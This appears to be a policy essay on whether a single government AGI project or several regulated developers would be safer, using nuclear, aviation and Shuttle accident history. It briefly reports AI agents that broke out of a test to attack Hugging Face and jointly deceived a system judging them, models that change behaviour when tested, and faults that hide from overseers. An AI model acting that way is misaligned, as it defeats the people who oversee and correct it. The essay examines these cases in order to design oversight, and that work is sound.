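*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the American government alone. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development, but asks how it could make doing so less dangerous. She proposes seven safety features, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The table pairs each feature with a failure it might have prevented. The Manhattan Project comparison is hers, and the other failures come from the accident record.

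| Safety feature | What it would involve | Historical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams must report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders, and staff can object through a protected channel | The officials who launched Challenger never heard that engineers had advised against it |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run, and restarting requires evidence of safety | NASA kept flying the Shuttle while engineers studied the foam that later destroyed Columbia |
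| Board oversight | Civilian experts have legal power to refuse a new training run or use of a model | The board overseeing American weapons plants could only advise |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the risk of catastrophe | NASA's safety office for the boosters reported to the people it was meant to check |
| Geopolitics division | A separate office tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises | Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their lack of caution on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress |
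| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check whether other countries obey a treaty | Hanford released radioactive iodine over its neighbours to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how much authority AI systems have over AI research and how far they may speed it up | No close match in older industries |

The pause protocol gives junior staff the most power. An employee who suspected imminent danger would call a duty officer, who would stop the run. The duty officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A longer pause would need approval from more senior staff and finally from the board. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse this power, so she also describes a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause.

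To start training again, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe, and more than a simple majority of the board would have to agree. These rules would put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead, whereas the night before the Challenger launch the engineers had in effect to prove that flying was dangerous.

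The dissent channel borrows from the civilian nuclear regulator, the NRC. When an NRC employee formally disagrees with a technical decision, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the case. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let a representative argue on the employee's behalf, because fear of retaliation has often discouraged people from using such channels.

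One clear advantage of a single project is that it could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause shows how much that worry can matter.

These features would make an AI project more like Rickover's reactor programme. But Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A government that had founded the project to beat China might change the rules instead, and she recognises that fear of adversaries could lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe.

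The features she proposes also add little scrutiny from people outside the government. Congress would create the board and could receive an inspector general's reports, but the press, the courts and foreign scientists would see very little. The board would struggle to recruit independent experts, because the project might have hired most of the people who understand frontier systems. She suggests recruiting from small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research.

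### Fewer people looking for faults

Daniel Kokotajlo argues against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025). He expects the first developer of AGI to hide it for months while using it to build better systems. Only a few dozen people would be assigned to check whether those systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and they would hesitate to consult outside experts who might leak.

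He proposes giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models a company uses internally. The company would publish its safety case and let employees criticise it in public without asking permission, but keep the weights secret so that terrorists could not run the models. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems.

That estimate is a guess, and expertise and access may matter more than numbers. After six days on site, a handful of investigators corrected OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack. They could do this because the company let them read its agents' reasoning, and even ten thousand researchers might have missed the error if they could only send questions to a model.

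One objection to openness is that it makes rivals race harder. Kokotajlo used to believe this, but now thinks rivals will race almost as hard as they can anyway. He also expects China to find out through spying, as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while most of Congress knew nothing about it. His reply is more convincing about China than about smaller companies, which have no comparable spies and might learn from an announcement that a new capability was possible.

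His argument is mainly against secrecy, and his scenario involves a private company working with the White House. A company could hide its progress without any merger, and a government could in principle run a single project openly. But centralising would probably make secrecy harder to break. An employee who resigns from a company can usually warn the public in general terms, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic, whereas someone who reveals classified information risks prison. There would also be no rival companies to notice that something was wrong.

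### Second chances and hidden faults

Air travel became safer partly because investigators could study each crash and airlines could keep flying. Nuclear plants replaced dangerous vessels after chain reactions had killed workers. The accidents in both industries were terrible, but enough people and institutions survived to learn from them.

Developers may not be able to solve severe misalignment by trial and error. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of AI systems more powerful than people would be irreversible. Kokotajlo contrasts AGI with SpaceX's Starship rocket. When a Starship explodes, its engineers can find the mistake in their simulations and launch another rocket. They can also calculate with the laws of physics, whereas no known laws predict what goals a large AI model will acquire in training.

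The most encouraging pattern in the historical record is that industries became safer by learning from disasters, as American airlines did under competition and Soviet nuclear plants did under a monopoly. If the worst AI accidents allow no second try, that pattern may not apply to them, which weakens the case for competitors and monopolies alike. It also makes precursor events such as near misses more valuable, because they would be the only events anyone could learn from.

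AI has already had such events. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together to deceive a system they believed was judging them, at a time when people could still stop them. The 1977 fault at Davis-Besse was a similar opportunity to learn, because the reactor was at low power and the mistake that later melted the core at Three Mile Island did little harm there. A weak AI system that misbehaves may likewise show what a stronger one would do, if the developer reports it and others act on the report.

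Some AI faults may produce no warning. Kokotajlo divides alignment failures into those that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them, and those that do not. Developers will find many of the second kind, and could wrongly conclude that they are finding everything. Suppose training produces 50 alignment faults over several years, and each independently has a 2% chance of being the first kind. The chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The 50 and the 2% are invented, but they show how a small proportion of hidden faults could matter.

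Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. Inspecting a cracked rail, by contrast, does not change how it looks. A low number of reported incidents is therefore even weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for Soviet airlines.

Another difference from aircraft is that AI systems can do harm before they leave the laboratory. An airliner cannot crash before it flies, so a regulator can inspect and approve the design in time. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model could be dangerous even before its training ends. A regulator that examined only finished products would act too late, so inspectors would need access to the laboratory.

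Investigators would also have less time. METR and Redwood Research published their findings about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which is very fast by the standards of air crash investigations, but OpenAI launched a new flagship model about a week later. Automated research could make this worse. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours for review to keep up.

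A flaw in an AI model appears in every copy, as the flaw in the 737 MAX's software did in every aircraft of that type. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can fix or withdraw all the copies at once, which is easier than refitting a fleet of aircraft. But once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them. Even a perfectly run American project could not recall a dangerous model whose weights a foreign company had already released.

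### Why bombs are easier to guard

In War on the Rocks, Gibbons compares AI with nuclear weapons using "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Nuclear-armed states keep their weapons in military custody and build systems to prevent unauthorised use, while AI companies make money by distributing their products widely and quickly. Gibbons cites the Hugging Face attack to argue that surety is probably much harder to achieve for AI, since OpenAI could not even keep its agents inside a test environment.

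AI would also be harder to inspect than nuclear technology. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can distinguish fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a data centre holds no such physical evidence of whether a computation was permitted. She therefore recommends developing chips that can enforce the rules themselves, though research she cites suggests this could take several years.

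A state project could improve custody if it sold less and strengthened its security, and Forethought expects that a monopoly would find the weights easier to protect. But guards mainly protect against thieves and unauthorised users, and are much less useful against a model that pursues the wrong aims while authorised staff are using it. Nuclear custody also did not prevent accidents such as the fires at Rocky Flats.

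Daalder reports in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks the most powerful AI systems may soon be less like aeroplanes, whose dangers engineers and inspectors can manage, and more like material for nuclear weapons. The record of competing airlines under a strong regulator is the better guide if AI is more like an aeroplane. If it is more like bomb material, the case for government custody is stronger, but it does not follow that there should be only one developer, since the United States kept its bombs in state hands while two laboratories competed to design them.

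Gibbons also objects to leaving decisions about dangerous models to a few unelected company chiefs. A president can at least face impeachment, and the military can refuse an unlawful order. A single project would move the decision to elected officials, but it would also give one person more power. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal partly avoids this, because the president could order a halt at any time but would need the board's approval to proceed.

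### The race that a merger would leave in place

Governments can restrain companies that race each other, but no authority stands above the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues therefore see regulation as a much weaker remedy for racing between states. They also describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which several developers each judge for themselves whether a step is safe, and the least cautious one determines what happens to everyone. Merging the American developers would leave a single American judgement, but Chinese developers would still make their own.

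Some supporters of racing argue that a large American lead would make AI development safer. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that the United States could use part of its lead to slow down and do more alignment work. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack before the lead became decisive, and that an American government in front would choose to use the time for safety. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power at home.

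They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence partly because they do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. A classified American project would create much of that secrecy, and Chinese leaders could reasonably take it as a sign that the race had begun. China might then start racing in response, creating the threat that had been used to justify the project.

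Misjudging a rival can also make a project reckless. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the office that tracks China separate from the teams building AI, because those teams would have a motive to exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that rivals could share safety methods even if they agreed on nothing else. No government benefits when another loses control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share any alignment method that works. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use nuclear weapons without authorisation. A secret project could do the same, but it would first have to decide which safety methods would also help China build more capable systems. Forethought goes further and proposes a treaty that China would be invited to join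 as a non-founding member.

### Which assumptions favour one project

The formula for combining the risks of several developers, 1 − (1 − p)^n, can show how much depends on quantities nobody has measured. All the inputs here are assumptions. Suppose a developer with good outside scrutiny and no American rival would have a 2% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, even with China competing. Suppose also that racing among four American developers would multiply each one's risk by 1.5 or 3. Merging them would remove that effect, but the loss of scrutiny would multiply the 2% risk by 2 or 6, giving 4% or 12%.

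The total risk from four developers also depends on how many of their flaws are the same. In the table, "half" means that half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw that all four share.

| Racing multiplies risk by (assumed) | Shared faults (assumed) | Total risk from four developers | Safer choice if one project's risk is 4% | Safer choice if one project's risk is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
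| 1.5 | None | 11.5% | One project | Four developers, narrowly |
| 1.5 | Half | 7.3% | One project | Four developers |
| 1.5 | All | 3.0% | Four developers | Four developers |
| 3 | None | 21.9% | One project | One project |
| 3 | Half | 14.1% | One project | One project |
| 3 | All | 6.0% | One project | Four developers |

A single project is safer in most rows if losing scrutiny only doubles its risk. If losing scrutiny multiplies its risk by six, a single project is safer only when racing is very harmful and the developers' faults are at least partly independent. The 2% starting point matters much less because, while the risks are small, changing it changes the risk on both sides of the comparison in roughly the same proportion.

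History gives rough hints about the multipliers. American reactors and airlines did not become measurably less safe when competition increased under an active regulator, which suggests that racing multiplied their risk by little more than 1. China's small coal mines had several times the death rate of the state mines, but weak inspection and poverty also contributed. Aeroflot, which faced little outside scrutiny, had a death rate about 14 times that of the large American airlines, though its bad runways explain some of the gap. The Navy's record suggests that a programme with strict internal checks can lose most outside scrutiny without becoming much less safe. METR found incidents at every major AI company, which suggests that many faults are shared and favours keeping several developers.

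The table favours the single project in two ways. First, it assumes that the project takes no more dangerous steps than one company would. If the project trained four dangerous systems with a 4% risk each and independent faults, its total risk would be about 15%, more than the 11.5% in the first row.

Second, the table leaves out any effect merging would have on China. Suppose Chinese developers add a 5% risk. With racing at 1.5, half the faults shared and a single American project at 4%, merging reduces the total worldwide risk from 11.9% to 8.8%. If the merger frightened China into hurrying and its risk rose above about 8%, that advantage would disappear. Merging could also make China more cautious, for instance by leading to a treaty, which would make the benefit larger than the table implies.

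### Several developers under a strong regulator

The government could regulate the companies more strictly instead of merging them. A regulator could require incident reports, inspect laboratories, set a common limit on the speed of development, and stop any work that broke the rules. In Gan's model of the AI race, such a limit gave three companies the same incentives as a single one. The companies would also still have rivals to find faults in their systems.

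Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that the government lacks the people and computers to do this. Hatheway writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry, and that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, relies on voluntary agreements. Under one plan the White House considered in May 2026, intelligence officials would have reviewed new models without necessarily being able to block them.

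An AI regulator short of experts and computing power might end up like the FAA, which relied on Boeing's employees to check the 737 MAX. But a national project would need the same scarce experts, leaving even fewer outside the project to check its work. Congress could pay for expertise and require companies to provide computing power for tests.

The harder question is whether politicians would let the regulator act. David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, writes in the Los Angeles Times (*There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power*, 2026) that the government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly, whoever is president. If he is right, regulation could easily fail, but a state project would have the same problem. A government that could not stop a private company would be unlikely to stop its own project just as it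 was about to overtake China.

Competing companies could also agree to slow down, but competition law makes this risky. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat such a pact as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Current and former antitrust officials quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* mostly doubt that companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. Under guidance from 2014, companies are already unlikely to face legal trouble for properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats.

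That guidance does not settle whether rivals may agree on when to release a model or how fast to develop the next one. AI companies could therefore probably share incident reports now, but would be wise to get the government's approval before agreeing to limit how fast they develop models. A limit set by law would avoid the problem, as would a merger, since a single project would have no rivals to make an agreement with.

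### Peer inspection on the nuclear model

American nuclear utilities began inspecting one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island, and several writers want AI developers to do the same. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, argues that a reckless company can put pressure on the other large AI companies to follow, and that one bad accident could damage them all. He thinks government regulation is still essential but that companies can start regulating themselves sooner.

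Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, credits its success to the industry supplying its best experts as inspectors. He thinks a review by people who do not know what to look for can be worse than none. He also distinguishes INPO's job of helping the industry learn about new risks from the government's job of punishing companies that break rules. A company may be more open with inspectors who cannot fine it. In the KPBS interview *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he said the arrangement began as informal and non-binding, so AI developers would not need to wait for a law.

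There is good reason to doubt that AI companies would cooperate as the utilities did. Unlike a utility with a local monopoly, an AI company that lent its best researchers as inspectors, or admitted a rival's staff, might give away the methods that keep it ahead. Victor accepts that few companies would lend key employees, but thinks an independent body that paid well could hire enough top engineers who worry about alignment. That body would be more like METR than INPO. It could keep secrets more easily, but its inspectors might know less about how the newest systems work.

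INPO also relied on pressure from the NRC and the utilities' mutual insurer. AI companies have no equivalent regulator, and some insurers are trying to avoid covering AI altogether. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked the government to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems. She sees a possible benefit, because companies that had to pay for their own mistakes would have more reason to prevent them. That would help with everyday errors, but as Shavell's argument predicts, a company would still have too little incentive to prevent accidents whose damages exceed its total value.

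The White House accord of September 2026 does not supply the missing pressure on developers. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will work only with binding enforcement or federal oversight. Congress could provide some of that pressure by requiring developers to insure one another, as reactor owners must, so that each would have money at stake in the others' safety.

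A single American AI project would have no domestic peers to inspect it, so it would have to look for them abroad. The World Association of Nuclear Operators is a precedent. Plant operators founded it in 1989 after Chernobyl, and it included the Soviet Union from the start. Its members inspect one another's civilian power plants, and Victor writes that it now helps review nearly every reactor in the world. But its inspectors do not visit weapons plants, and a secret AI project built to beat China would probably be just as closed to foreign inspectors.
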